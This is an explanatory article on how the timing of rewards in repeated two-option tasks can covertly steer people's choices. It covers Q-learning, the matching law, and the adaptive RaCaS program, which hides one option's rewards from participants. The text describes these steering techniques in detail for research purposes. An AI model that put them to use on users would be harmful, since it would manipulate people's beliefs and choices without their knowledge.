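# How Much Influence Over Human Choice Is Possible From Sequential Feedback Alone

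## What does it mean to influence someone through feedback alone?

Sequential feedback is the series of outcomes a person sees while making the same kind of choice repeatedly, one outcome after each choice. Slot-machine players get it with every pull, and so do people who keep checking an app for something new. Most people go back to options that rewarded them and drift away from those that didn't. This gives some power to the designer, the person or system that decides the outcomes. A designer can shift later choices by deciding when earlier ones are rewarded, without arguing for an option, lying about it or making it worth more in total than the alternative. Psychologists have studied how rewards shape behaviour for more than a century, at first mostly in animals. Attempts to measure how far the timing of rewards alone can shift a person's choices, and to have software control that timing,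 are much more recent.

### The two-armed bandit

The usual laboratory setting is the two-armed bandit, in which a person repeatedly chooses between two options and can learn their payoffs only by trying them. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) describes a version for an open competition in which researchers submitted schemes for steering strangers toward one of the options.

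A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, sees a black side and a white side on her screen. She chooses between them 100 times, trying to collect as many rewards as she can. After each click, the screen shows whether she has won a reward. She might click black and win, click black again and get nothing, then try white and get nothing there either before going back to black. She is paid 40 cents for taking part plus one cent for each reward, according to *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025).

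A hidden reward schedule, which is a rule or list, sets which options would give a reward on each trial. It could be black, white, both or neither. The designer wants her to choose one of the two, the target option, but nothing on the screen marks it. Bias is the percentage of trials on which she picks the target, so 70 clicks on the target out of 100 is a bias of 70%. A bias of 50% means no influence if the two options are otherwise alike. But Wilson and Collins (2019) point out in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* that some participants just press buttons at random, perhaps favoring one side. If black is the target, someone who happens to like black would score above 50% even without a designer's influence, so one person's score is weak evidence of influence.

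She also never learns what reward the other side would have given. This is partial feedback, and much of the designer's power depends on it. A session has 200 potential outcomes, two per trial, and she sees only 100 of them. Under full feedback she would see both outcomes on every trial, and a patient participant could count them.

A static schedule is a list of rewards that the designer writes in advance and uses for everyone. An adaptive schedule responds to the person's choices. After each choice, a program uses the history so far to set the reward for each side on the next trial, before she chooses again. When Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, adapted the task so that a program could learn to steer people in it, they had the task fetch the reward information before each choice. Even an adaptive designer therefore has to set rewards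 without knowing what the person will choose next.

### Why experimenters ration the rewards

The oldest principle in this area is the law of effect. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, held that when an animal responds to a situation in several ways, the responses that bring satisfaction become more likely when the situation recurs, other things being equal, and those that bring discomfort become less likely. He therefore advised getting the animal to perform the desired act, "rewarding him when he does, and punishing him when he does not."

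Delay was one of the "other things". Thorndike imagined a cat in a box whose door opens some time after the cat turns a button. With a delay of one second the cat would learn quickly, and with 500 seconds it would almost certainly never learn. In the bandit task, feedback comes immediately after every click, so the designer doesn't use this kind of delay to influence choices, and "timing" here means which trials give a reward.

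Without restrictions, the law of effect would make the designer's problem trivial. The designer could reward the target every time, never reward the other option, and wait. But this would reveal little about influence, because the target really would be the better option and the person would be right to choose it.

Experimenters therefore impose a reward budget, a fixed number of rewards that the designer must assign to each option. In Dan and Loewenstein's version, each option must carry a reward on exactly 25 of the 100 trials. Someone who clicked only black or only white would collect 25 rewards, and someone who tossed a coin on each trial would average 25. Neither option offers more rewards overall, so if people as a group lean toward the target, the placement of the rewards must have caused it.

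The law of effect doesn't determine which 25 trials the designer should use, and about 6 × 10^46 static schedules fit the budget. One common-sense answer relies on the primacy effect, the tendency of early experiences to weigh heavily, and puts all of the target's rewards at the beginning and all of the other side's at the end. Dan and Loewenstein compare the problem to planning a seminar with a different guest each week. You know from past years which few lecturers are really interesting, and you can't find more of them, so you have to decide when in the year to schedule them to keep students coming.

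### Q-learning, with numbers

To do better than common sense, a designer needs a learner model, meaning a model that predicts a person's next choice from her past choices and rewards. The standard starting point is Q-learning, a rule that keeps a running estimate of each option's value and mostly picks the higher. Suthaharan, Corlett and Ang (2021), in *Computational modeling of behavioral tasks*, write it out for the two-armed bandit. Both estimates start at zero. After each choice, the estimate for the chosen option changes like this:

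Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the outcome, which in this task is 1 for a reward and 0 for no reward. The difference r − Q is the prediction error, the gap between what the learner got and what it expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap is added to the estimate. At α = 1, the new estimate depends only on the latest outcome. The estimate for the unchosen option does not change.

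A second formula, the softmax rule, turns the two estimates into a probability:

P(target) = exp(β·Q(target)) / (exp(β·Q(target)) + exp(β·Q(other)))

The number β controls how closely choices follow the estimates. At β = 0, the learner is equally likely to choose either option, whatever it has seen. With a large β, it nearly always chooses the option with the higher estimate.

Take α = 0.5 and β = 2, values picked for easy arithmetic, and follow four trials:

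| Trial | Chance of picking target | Choice | Outcome | Q(target) afterwards | Q(other) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | target | reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 73% | target | nothing | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 62% | other | nothing | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 62% | target | reward | 0.625 | 0 |

On trial 1 the prediction error is 1 − 0 = 1, and the learner adds half of it to the target's estimate, raising it to 0.5. The softmax rule then puts the chance of choosing the target on trial 2 at e^1 / (e^1 + e^0), or 73%. On trial 2 the learner expects 0.5 and gets nothing, so the estimate drops by half the error, to 0.25. Trial 3 changes nothing because the learner expected zero from the other option and got zero. The reward on trial 4 raises the target's estimate to 0.625, and the chance of choosing it on trial 5 is 78%.

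Now suppose the designer has to place one of the other option's 25 rewards in this stretch. If it goes on trial 3, the learner receives it, Q(other) rises to 0.5, and the chance of choosing the target on trial 4 falls from 62% to 38%. If it goes on trial 2, when the learner chooses the target, the learner doesn't see it, so Q(other) doesn't change and the chance stays at 62%. Both placements use up one reward, but the learner is 24 percentage points more likely to choose the target on trial 4 if the reward goes on trial 2.

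A designer can also use the fact that the rule doesn't update the estimate for an unchosen option. A learner that got nothing from the other side early on will keep its low estimate until it tries that side again. Because the low estimate makes it choose that side less often, it seldom collects the evidence that would correct the estimate.

The same arithmetic shows a limit to this influence. Without the budget constraint, the designer could reward every choice of the target and no choice of the other option. This learner's estimates would then approach 1 for the target and 0 for the other option. Under the softmax rule, the learner would choose the target 88% of the time, so about one choice in eight would still go to the option that is never rewarded. No schedule could do better, and those remaining choices come from noise in how the learner chooses.

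People are not Q-learners. Wilson and Collins describe rival models in which a person tends to repeat her earlier choices whether or not they were rewarded. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption that a handful of gradually updated numbers can both summarize past rewards and drive the next choice. The entry that won the competition, with an average bias of 69.8%, came from a hunch that people like regular patterns, something a plain running estimate of value cannot represent. Q-learning is still worth describing in full because it is the simplest model in which the order of rewards matters even when their number stays the same.

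### Feedback, incentive and deception

Persuasion gives someone reasons, or at least claims, that she can dispute. The designer of a reward schedule makes no claim about either option. Lying would mean telling the worker that she had won when she would get no money, or that a click had failed when it had paid. In the bandit task, the screen reports each outcome truthfully and the rewards arrive as assigned.

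Paying more for one option is the nearest neighbour, and behavioural researchers have a formula for what it does. The generalized matching equation, as *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* (2026) presents it, is

log(B1/B2) = a·log(R1/R2) + log b

where B1 and B2 are the rates at which someone chooses each option, R1 and R2 are the rates of reward those choices produce, a is sensitivity to the difference in reward, and b covers any other leaning. Experiments with animals put a at about 0.8. With that value and no other leaning, an option that yields twice the rewards gets about 64% of the choices, and one that yields four times the rewards gets about 75%. An equal budget stops the designer from simply buying choices in this way.

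It stops this only for the rewards the designer assigns, though. The equation is about the rewards that choices actually produce, which can differ. A person who mostly clicks the target finds most of its rewards and misses many of the others, so in her experience the target does give more rewards. Influence through feedback alone depends on this difference between the rewards assigned and the rewards collected.

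It is harder to say whether this is honest. Participants in the competition gave informed consent, knew the goal, and got the money they had earned. They didn't know that each side had the same 25 rewards, or that an algorithm decided when and where those rewards would appear. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues write that the competition aimed to "covertly influence" people. *Attractor Inversion* (2026), a paper on detecting such schedules, likewise describes systems that "covertly steer user behavior."

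One can defend the practice on the grounds that every outcome on the screen is true, nobody promised the worker that the payoffs would be random, and someone sets the payoffs in any task that has them. On this view, she has the facts and is responsible for what she infers from them.

The opposing view is that she reads the outcomes as information about the two options, when in an adaptive session they are partly a response to her choices. The winning program released many of the other option's rewards only while a participant was firmly committed to the target, and so was unlikely to see them. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues write that participants came away with a "false estimate of reality," built from outcomes that were individually true. Not telling her that the session adapts looks a lot like concealment, because knowing it would change how she reads every outcome.

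The charge of concealment seems stronger against adaptive schedules than static ones, since a static list would have given any worker the same rewards. *Decisional enhancement and autonomy* (Felsen, Castelo and Reiner, 2013) studied public attitudes to nudges using a distinction between influence on conscious thought and influence on subconscious processes. The charge doesn't fit neatly into that distinction either, because the worker is conscious of every reward but can't see how the rewards are arranged.

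### What "how much" can mean

The obvious measure of influence is how far people's choices shift. A bias of 69.8% is about 20 points above the 50% expected without influence, and means that people clicked the target a little over twice as often as the other side. This is an average, and some people under the same program hardly shifted their choices.

A large shift can also be brief. Under the winning program, the average bias rose through most of the session, but the program was giving rewards the whole time, and a 100-trial session can't show what people would choose the next day. Q-learning predicts that the bias would fade quickly without rewards. The learner in the table has a 78% chance of choosing the target, but if all rewards stop, that chance falls to 54% after three unrewarded clicks on the target.

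How much the influence costs a person depends heavily on the comparison. With equal reward budgets, someone who clicks the target 100 times collects 25 rewards, the same number that someone choosing at random would expect. Participants under the winning program also averaged about 25, so by that standard the steering cost them nothing. (Regret, the theorists' measure of how much more the best single option would have earned, is also near zero.) But Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also compared participants with one another. Those who split their choices fairly evenly, with a bias between 40% and 60%, collected 28 rewards on average, against 24.6 for everyone else. The difference is worth 3.4 cents, about an eighth of what the more flexible group made from rewards. Nobody was assigned to be flexible, so the comparison can't prove that the bias caused the loss. One plausible explanation is that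 the program often left the other side's rewards until the final trials, when only people still willing to switch would find them.

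## What do reinforcement schedules do to human behaviour?

A reinforcement schedule is a rule that sets which responses earn a reward. B. F. Skinner came to the idea around 1930, when he was running out of food pellets one Saturday afternoon and asked why he had to reward every bar press his rats made. He began giving a pellet only for the first press made at least a minute after the last pellet. To his amazement, the rats pressed more. Carl Cheney tells the story in a foreword to *Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957), which describes what such rules do to behaviour. The book draws on more than 70,000 recorded hours and about a quarter of a billion responses, mostly from pigeons.

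### Four schedules and their patterns

A ratio schedule gives a reward after a certain number of responses, while an interval schedule rewards the first response after some time has passed. Either requirement can be fixed or vary unpredictably around an average, which gives four basic schedules. The patterns below come from Skinner's pigeons, as described in Macmillan's *Intermittent reinforcement schedules*, a textbook figure, and Ferster and Skinner's work.

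| Schedule | What earns the reward | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every 50th response, say | A pause after each reward, then a fast, constant rate until the next |
| Variable ratio | A number of responses that varies around an average | Fast and steady |
| Fixed interval | The first response after one minute, say | Slow after each reward, then faster as the next one comes due |
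| Variable interval | The first response after a time that varies around an average | Steady, but slower than on a ratio schedule |

Skinner recorded responses with a pen that moved up one step at each peck as the paper rolled past, so a steeper line meant faster pecking. On a fixed-interval schedule, the line curves upward between rewards in what he called a "fairly smoothly accelerating scallop" (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record. Chapter 10*, 2022).

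The difference in what extra effort earns can explain the gap between ratio and interval schedules. On a ratio schedule, a pigeon that pecks twice as fast gets twice as many rewards, but on a one-minute interval schedule it can't get more than 60 an hour, however fast it pecks.

Ferster and Skinner also showed how tightly a signal could control the pattern. They gave a pigeon a visual "clock" that tracked the time left in each interval and waited until the bird's pecking followed the clock. When they then ran the clock backward, the scallop inverted. They used no statistics and judged by eye when a bird's performance had become stable, which was defensible because the changes were so large. But because they waited for stability, the famous patterns mostly describe animals that had plenty of time to settle.

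People respond less uniformly than animals. Reed (2020), in *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task*, had 40 students press a space bar for points on variable-ratio schedules that gave a reward every 10, 30 or 60 presses on average. Each press subtracted one point and each reward added 60. Half of the students also had to count backwards aloud in sevens. Animals tend to respond fastest at moderate ratios, and so did the students who were counting, whose fastest pressing came at the 30-press ratio. The students who weren't counting slowed down steadily as the ratio rose.

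The students who slowed down better understood the payoffs. A press gained five points on average at the lowest ratio, one point at the middle ratio and nothing at the highest. Reed concludes that people have a fairly mechanical way of responding to schedules and a more deliberate one, and that the deliberate one takes over much of their responding when nothing else occupies them. So a designer can't predict the effect of a schedule from the schedule alone, because it also depends on how much attention the person has to spare.

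Persistence matters in the two-armed bandit because the target gives a reward on only a quarter of the trials, and the designer needs people to keep choosing it between rewards. Speed itself doesn't matter, because the session has a fixed number of choices.

### Persistence after the rewards stop

Extinction is the phase in which a response no longer earns a reward. A response that was rewarded only some of the time often lasts longer in extinction than one that was rewarded every time, a pattern called the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

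The Q-learning rule from the previous section predicts the opposite. Suppose the same learner has α = 0.5 and β = 2, and its estimate for the other option is zero. If the target has always been rewarded, its estimate is close to 1, and three unrewarded choices bring it down to 0.125. If the target has been rewarded half the time, its estimate averages 0.5, and three unrewarded choices bring it down to about 0.06. The learner that was always rewarded is still more likely to choose the target, by 56% to 53%. A designer who relied on this model would not anticipate the extra persistence.

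*Affective–associative two-process theory* describes one explanation, that the learner reacts to the number of expected rewards that fail to arrive. Someone used to a reward for every response has missed ten rewards after ten unrewarded responses. Someone used to one reward in four needs 40 unrewarded responses to miss the same number, so they take longer to notice the change.

A rival explanation, proposed by E. J. Capaldi in 1966, is that an animal on a partial schedule remembers a recent miss when the next reward arrives, and so learns to treat misses as a sign that a reward may follow. During extinction, the animal keeps encountering the same signal that used to come before food. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb tested the two explanations against each other in conditioning experiments with animals and, as their title indicates, favoured learning from the misses in *The Partial Reinforcement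 Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials Rather Than Reinforcement Rate*.

Hochman and Erev (2013) offer a version of the same idea for human choice in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*. They assume that people choose whatever paid best in similar past situations, and their model fitted best when "similar" meant the same sequence of four recent outcomes. Suppose an option has paid at random half the time. About one in every 16 runs of four tries will have been all misses, and the try after such a run will have paid half the time, so a person who has just had four misses has some reason to carry on. A person who was paid every time lacks that reason, having no memory of a payoff after four misses.

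Hochman and Erev also measured the drawbacks of partial rewards. Their participants made repeated choices in a training phase, in which the experimenters promoted one option by rewarding it, and then in an extinction phase. Partial rewards made people choose the promoted option more during extinction but less during training, and the loss in training was much larger than the later gain. In another experiment, partial rewards reduced choices of the promoted option overall when the alternative was attractive and increased them when it wasn't. When a designer has equal budgets for the target and the alternative, the two are equally good, so partial rewards seem likely to do more harm than good unless the designer can place the alternative's rewards where people won't find them.

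Some human results show the opposite. *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change* describes an experiment by McComas and colleagues in which students clicked buttons for points worth money. The two buttons paid 8 points and 1 point against a yellow background, and 2 points and 1 point against a green one, all on variable-interval schedules averaging 30 seconds. Two of the three students who completed the experiment kept clicking longer after the points stopped when the background was yellow, the colour that had come with larger rewards. The experiment varied the size of rewards, not their frequency, and only three people completed it, so it hardly refutes the claim that people persist longer when rewarded less, but it does make that claim hard to treat as a law of human behaviour.

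### The matching law

Schedules on a single response can't say how someone will divide their choices between two options. Richard Herrnstein took up that problem in 1961 by giving pigeons two keys, each of which paid grain for the first peck after an unpredictable interval. As Ainslie (2015) recounts, the birds split their pecks between the keys in the same proportion as the keys delivered grain. This is the matching law:

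B1/(B1 + B2) = R1/(R1 + R2)

As in the previous section, B is the rate of response and R is the rate of reward those responses produce. If the left key yields 40 rewards an hour and the right key 20, two thirds of the pecks go to the left key.

On these schedules, a pigeon does better by pecking both keys than by putting every peck on the richer one. A reward that has become available stays on its key until the bird collects it, so a key the bird has ignored for a while is more likely to have one waiting. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands on Neural Computation* points out that matching is optimal or nearly so under these conditions, which are also the conditions where researchers find it most consistently. In the bandit task, by contrast, a reward on the side the worker doesn't click is gone by the next trial.

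*Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* reports that in most studies animals choose the better option less often than Herrnstein's matching law predicts, a pattern called undermatching. William Baum's generalized matching equation from the previous section, log(B1/B2) = a·log(R1/R2) + log b, accounts for this pattern. When a and b both equal 1, the equation reduces to Herrnstein's law. A sensitivity a below 1 means undermatching, and a value of b other than 1 means a side bias, a preference for one option that the rewards don't explain.

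The data in *Effect of Required Response Force Using a Pedaling Task on the Sensitivity* (González, Buriticá and dos Santos, 2026) show how to tell the two apart. Five adults pedalled an exercise bike for points exchangeable for money, and used arrow keys to choose which of two on-screen bicycles their pedalling would drive. Pedalling each bicycle earned points on its own variable-interval schedule for 200 seconds at a time.

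In one condition, the upper bicycle had a reward ready every 15 seconds on average, and the lower one every 60 seconds. The first participant got 11 rewards from the upper bicycle and 2 from the lower, and spent 148 seconds, or 74% of the time, on the upper. Under strict matching, it would have been 85%. When the schedules were later reversed, the participant got 3 rewards from the upper bicycle and 11 from the lower, but still spent 42% of the time on the upper, twice the 21% expected under strict matching.

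With time as the measure of choice, and logarithms to base 10, these conditions give two equations:

log(148.0/52.0) = a·log(11/2) + log b, or 0.455 = 0.740a + log b

log(84.7/115.3) = a·log(3/11) + log b, or −0.134 = −0.564a + log b

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.589 = 1.304a, so a is about 0.45. Putting that back in gives log b = 0.12, so b is about 1.3. The log ratio of this person's choices changed less than half as much as the log ratio of rewards, and they would have favoured the upper bicycle by 1.3 to 1 even with equal rewards. A fit across all five pairs of schedules in that session gives a lower sensitivity, about 0.33.

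If the upper bicycle had been the target, that leaning alone would have produced a bias of 57%.

### Melioration

Melioration is a proposed explanation of how choices come to follow the matching law. It holds that people and animals keep shifting toward the option with the higher local return, which is the rewards (R) it has yielded per choice of it (B). The shifting stops when the local returns are equal, so that R1/B1 = R2/B2, which can be rearranged into the matching law. *The active time model of concurrent choice* therefore treats melioration as a direct derivative of the law.

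But equal local returns don't guarantee the most rewards. Suppose option A pays 20% of the time whenever you choose it. Option B works like an interval schedule. On each trial, if no reward is already waiting at B, there is a 10% chance that one appears, and it stays until you choose B. The best regular plan is to choose A seven times and then B once. Each choice of B succeeds 57% of the time, because a reward has had eight chances to appear, and the plan earns about 24.6 rewards per 100 trials.

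Someone following melioration wouldn't stick to the original plan. B rewards 57% of visits and A rewards 20%, so they start visiting B more often. When they choose B one time in three, it still rewards 27% of visits. When they choose it half the time, it rewards 19%, and they stop shifting towards it because the two options now look about equally good. By then they get only 19.5 rewards per 100 trials, a fifth less than under the original plan and slightly less than if they never chose B. Their choices also match their rewards almost perfectly, with half of the choices going to B and 49% of the rewards coming from it.

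People face this kind of problem in experiments that pair a ratio schedule with an interval schedule. In *Human choice on concurrent variable-interval variable-ratio schedules* (Silberberg and colleagues, 1991), adults pressed two buttons for warmth from a heat lamp. At first their choices were close to matching. After discrimination training, which teaches people to tell situations apart, they moved toward the split that brought the most reward. In *Human choice in concurrent ratio-interval schedules of reinforcement* (Savastano and Fantino, 1994), people fell somewhere between matching and maximizing.

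Prelec (1982) judged that, for steady behaviour in general, the evidence from single and paired schedules "strongly favors the matching interpretation". But the human experiments support melioration less strongly than they may appear to. The drift would produce choices near matching, but other ways of learning could too. The effect of training also suggests that people drift mainly before they have worked out how the options differ. If so, a designer would gain most from melioration early on, or in a task too irregular for anyone to work out.

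### How many people match?

In the best-known test of the matching law in humans, Horne and Lowe (1993), *Determinants of human performance on concurrent schedules*, ran six experiments, each with five adults who pressed two keys to earn points worth money on variable-interval schedules. The generalized matching equation described only 13 of the 30 people with values typical of animals. Eight people divided their choices about evenly whatever the keys paid. Nine favoured the richer key less than the matching law requires (undermatching), seven came close to matching, three favoured the richer key more than the law requires (overmatching), and three pressed only the richer key.

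*Human choice and the matching law* (1986), a doctoral thesis that Fergus Lowe supervised at Bangor, reports a similar result, with the equation fitting the choices of 17 of 40 people. The thesis varied the same features of the task, so the counts may well include some of the same people and shouldn't be added together. Its most useful addition is a comparison with pigeons on the same schedules. The equation described the pigeons' choices well, so the poorer fit for people came from something about them or about how experimenters treat them.

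Horne and Lowe favour an explanation based on the participants themselves. Participants' behaviour closely matched the rules they reported in a questionnaire, which suggests that many were acting on a theory of the task (a later section covers what people know and suspect). But they answered the questionnaire after the session, so they could also have been describing what they had noticed themselves doing.

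In *Human sensitivity to reinforcement in operant choice*, Kollins, Newland and Critchfield (1997) reanalysed 311 data sets from 25 studies. They confirmed that people often depart from what the programmed rewards predict, but found that differences in procedure contributed heavily to the gap between people and animals. González and colleagues cite their median sensitivities as 0.70 for people and 0.85 for other animals. This difference is small, since at those values an option with four times the rewards of the alternative would get 73% of people's choices and 76% of other animals'.

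Sensitivity varies much more between people than between species. In the pedalling experiment, 18 of the 20 fitted sensitivities were below 0.4, and three were negative, meaning that the person slightly favoured the poorer option. At a sensitivity of 0.2, an option that gives four times as many rewards as the other attracts only 57% of choices. González and colleagues suspect that their 200-second schedules were too short. Participants often received only about ten rewards per schedule, which gave them little information about which option was better. Other brief experiments their paper cites found average sensitivities between 0.47 and 0.64.

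A designer with 100 trials has the same problem. If many people barely react when one option really does yield several times more reward, some will probably not react to a difference that exists only in the rewards they happen to collect.

### From steady behaviour to the order of rewards

Researchers usually test the matching law after behaviour has settled. In the rat experiments of *A Free-Operant Reward-Tracking Paradigm*, for example, each pair of schedules ran for three days and the researchers scored only the last day. A bandit session lasts only 100 clicks, and the designer does most of the work before behaviour has settled, in the period that such experiments leave out of their analysis.

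The law also predicts little about a task with equal budgets. If the designer scatters 25 rewards at random on each side, someone who clicks the target 70 times will collect about 17.5 rewards there and 7.5 from the other side. The target then gets 70% of her choices and provides 70% of her rewards, as Herrnstein's equation requires. But the equation would also hold if she clicked the target 50 times, or 90, because it is satisfied by every split. Melioration predicts no shift toward either option, since a click on either has a 25% chance of reward.

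To push people toward the target, the designer has to raise its local return above the other side's. This requires the same tactic as in the Q-learning example, putting the other side's rewards on trials when people are likely to choose the target. But neither law specifies which trials those are, or whether ten early rewards influence choice more than ten spread across the session.

Intuitions drawn from the matching law can wrongly predict the direction in which reward order affects choices. Herrera and Treviño (2015), in *Undesirable Choice Biases with Small Differences in the Spatial Structure of Chance Stimulus Sequences*, simulated a learner choosing between left and right over 100 trials. Each trial had a reward on one side, and both sides were equally likely to have it. Some reward sequences were fully random, while others never put the reward on the same side more than three times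 running. Unless the learner's choices were very noisy, the restricted sequences produced more runs of choices on one side, although the researchers had expected fewer based on the matching law. In some settings the learner also earned 2–3% less with the restricted sequences, even though both kinds of sequence divided the rewards about equally between the sides.

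## How far can reward timing shift a choice between two equal options?

The most direct measurements come from the Choice Engineering Competition, mentioned earlier, whose rules provided for one winner among static schedules and another among adaptive programs. Ohad Dan and Yonatan Loewenstein organised it to compare two methods of influencing choice. Choice architecture, the approach behind most "nudges", relies on qualitative principles such as the primacy effect, in which early rewards weigh heavily. Dan and Loewenstein proposed an alternative, choice engineering, in which the designer uses a quantitative model of the learner to calculate the chance of each choice after any history. The designer can then have a computer search the possible schedules for one that should produce a large bias.

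Entrants had to say which model or principle they had used. To help the engineers, the organisers had already tested 400 people on various static schedules and published their choices.

### What happened to simulated learners

Before testing any entries, Dan and Loewenstein tried several schedules on a simulated Q-learner, whose learning rule they knew exactly. These are the biases they found:

| How the designer built the schedule | Static | Adaptive |
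|---|---|---|
| All the target's rewards first, all the other side's last | 55% | – |
| Optimised for Q-learning | 64% | 70% |
| Optimised for a different model, CATIE | 53% | 52% |

The simple schedule achieves little because its early and late effects largely cancel. The learner comes to prefer the target during the first 25 trials and the other side during the last 25. The designer gains mainly from the 50 trials in between, when neither option is rewarded and the early preference fades gradually. The late preference can't carry over into further choices in the same way because the session ends.

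For the adaptive schedules, Dan and Loewenstein trained a neural network to set the rewards (the next section covers such programs). A well-optimised adaptive schedule can't do worse than a static one if its model is right, since the program can always ignore the person's choices and follow a fixed list. Here the adaptive schedule did six points better. A Q-learner's choices are partly random, so two identical learners soon have different histories, and a list that hides the other side's rewards from one may reveal them to the other.

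Optimising a reward schedule for the wrong model was worse than using no model at all. A computer search will exploit any quirk of the model it works with, and the resulting schedule has little effect on a learner without that quirk. Dan and Loewenstein saw this as a way to test models by how well schedules designed with them steer people's choices. Researchers usually judge a model by how well it fits choices people have already made, which favours complicated models unless the researchers find a fair way to penalise complexity. Steering gives complicated models no such advantage, though a good model can still lose if its designer searches badly for a schedule.

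### The CATIE model

Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a press release about the organisers' results, reports that the most effective schedule came from CATIE, a model designed by Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev. That schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone. CATIE stands for contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration, and one of these four tendencies determines the simulated person's choice on any trial.

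The contingent average is the most distinctive part. It resembles the habit that Hochman and Erev used to explain persistence after rewards stop, in which people judge an option only by past moments that followed the same run of outcomes. Suppose a person's seven clicks on the target have alternated between misses and rewards, starting and ending with a miss. The target has rewarded three of the seven clicks, or 43%. But she has just had a miss, and each of the three earlier misses came right before a reward, so her contingent average for the next click is 100%. If she had stopped one click earlier, just after a reward, it would have been zero. *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* finds that, across many kinds of changing two-option tasks, attending only to experiences that followed the same sequence is more effective than simply relying on recent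 experience.

The other three parts are simpler. Trend makes the person stay with an option whose latest payoffs have risen and leave one whose payoffs have fallen. Inertia makes her repeat her last choice whatever it paid. Exploration makes her try an option regardless of its past payoffs, more readily after a surprise. Mechanisms such as inertia make the model more realistic. According to *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, they also let CATIE explain the same findings as an earlier account while assuming that people hold less in working memory.

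These parts matter to a designer because they change when people are predicted to choose each option. In Q-learning, a reward immediately makes an option more attractive, and later misses can only reduce that effect. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* (2017), the research behind CATIE, found a more complicated pattern after a rare success from a risky option. People were relatively likely to choose that option on the next trial and least likely on the trial after that. They then became more likely to choose it for about 15 trials, before the likelihood fell again. If something similar happens when rewards are less rare, a designer who relies on Q-learning will place some rewards for the option they want people to avoid on trials when people are likely to choose it.

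### Two students and a hunch

The adaptive winner wasn't based on such a model. Haran Shani-Narkiss and Oren Amsalem entered the competition as PhD students in computational neuroscience, and *Behind RaCaS*, a first-person account of their work, describes how they began with static lists. They placed the target's rewards early and either postponed the other side's rewards or hid them. They hid rewards by assuming that people seldom switch right after a reward, which they called "if it ain't broke, don't fix it." Their best list produced a bias of about 64%, which wasn't significantly different from the static winner's.

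Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem got the idea for their adaptive program while watching colleagues test these lists. The colleagues kept saying that they had worked out the logic or knew how to get the rewards. The two researchers began to suspect that the feeling of having understood a pattern was attractive in itself, perhaps more so than the pennies. They built a program to supply that feeling on one side only and called it RaCaS, for Regularity as Carrot and Stick.

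The carrot is a regular pattern of rewards on the target, which changes as the session goes on:

| Trials | Rewarded clicks on the target |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | Every second |
| 12–25 | Every third |
| 26–40 | Every fourth |
| 41–60 | Every fifth |
| 61–80 | Every fourth |
| 81–100 | Every third |

A participant who clicked only the target would get nothing on her first click and a reward on her second. By trial 10 she would have five rewards and a simple rule that had always held: every second click pays off. A reward would then take three clicks, so she would have to work out a new rule, which she would soon confirm. The gaps between rewards would grow until trial 60 and then shorten. Following the table exactly would require 29 rewards, four more than the budget allows, so the target would run out of rewards around trial 87. In practice, the program also took into account how many trials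 and rewards remained.

The program penalizes a single click on the other side by halting the pattern, and doesn't restart it until she has recommitted to the target. If she goes ten clicks without a reward, the program switches to an easier version of the pattern to draw her back.

The program must also put 25 rewards on the other side. It places none there in the opening stage. Later it puts one there only on trials when the target also has a reward, or else at the end of the session. Suppose someone has learned that every fourth click on the target is rewarded and has just had three misses. She expects a reward on her next click there, so she has little reason to switch on the trial when the other side may have a reward too. The sensible time to try the other side would be just after a reward, when she knows her next click on the target will earn nothing, but she would find nothing on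 the other side either and would break the pattern.

With a loyal participant, the program can use up as many as 20 of the other side's rewards this way. Any left over come in the final trials, too late to change much.

### How well it worked

The organisers assigned each of 3,521 people to a single schedule. They used successive rejects, a method that drops the weakest entries as results come in and sends new participants to the stronger ones. RaCaS had 262 participants, split between two nearly identical versions. These participants chose the target 70.4% of the time under one version and 69.2% under the other, or 69.8% overall.

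Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.16, which means the average shift of 19.8 points was 1.16 times the standard deviation. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ, was therefore about 17 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one person in eight still ended up below 50%. The effect is large by the standards of psychology, but reward timing doesn't come close to controlling any particular person's choices.

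RaCaS had a smaller lead over the best static schedule, with 95% confidence intervals of 3 to 8 percentage points for one version and 2 to 7 for the other. The static schedule must therefore have averaged about 65%, so a designer could have produced most of the shift from 50% without seeing any choices. Adapting to the person's choices added about five points.

RaCaS participants earned, as mentioned earlier, only about what a coin-tosser would. This is a poorer result than it sounds. A person can do much better than a coin-tosser whenever rewards come in clusters. Under the simple schedule from the simulations, someone who stayed with the target until it stopped paying and then moved to the other side for good would collect nearly all 50. People under the other entries did earn more than chance. Those who split their choices fairly evenly averaged 30.6 rewards, and the rest averaged 28.6.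 (A later section explains why even complete steering need not cost a learner anything by the measure theorists use.)

### Why the bias feeds on itself

On average, a RaCaS participant made 70% of her clicks on the target but got about 75% of her rewards there. That is about 19 rewards from 70 clicks on the target and six or seven from 30 clicks on the other side, or reward rates of about 27% and 21%, although the two sides had equal reward budgets. A participant who judged the sides by her own results would conclude that the target was better.

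That conclusion makes her click the other side less. Because her clicks are then easier to predict, the program can hide more of the other side's rewards. On her rare visits she finds even fewer, which seems to confirm her belief. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues call this a vicious circle. The pattern only has to start it, because after the first few dozen trials the rewards a participant has and hasn't received give her a second reason to prefer the target.

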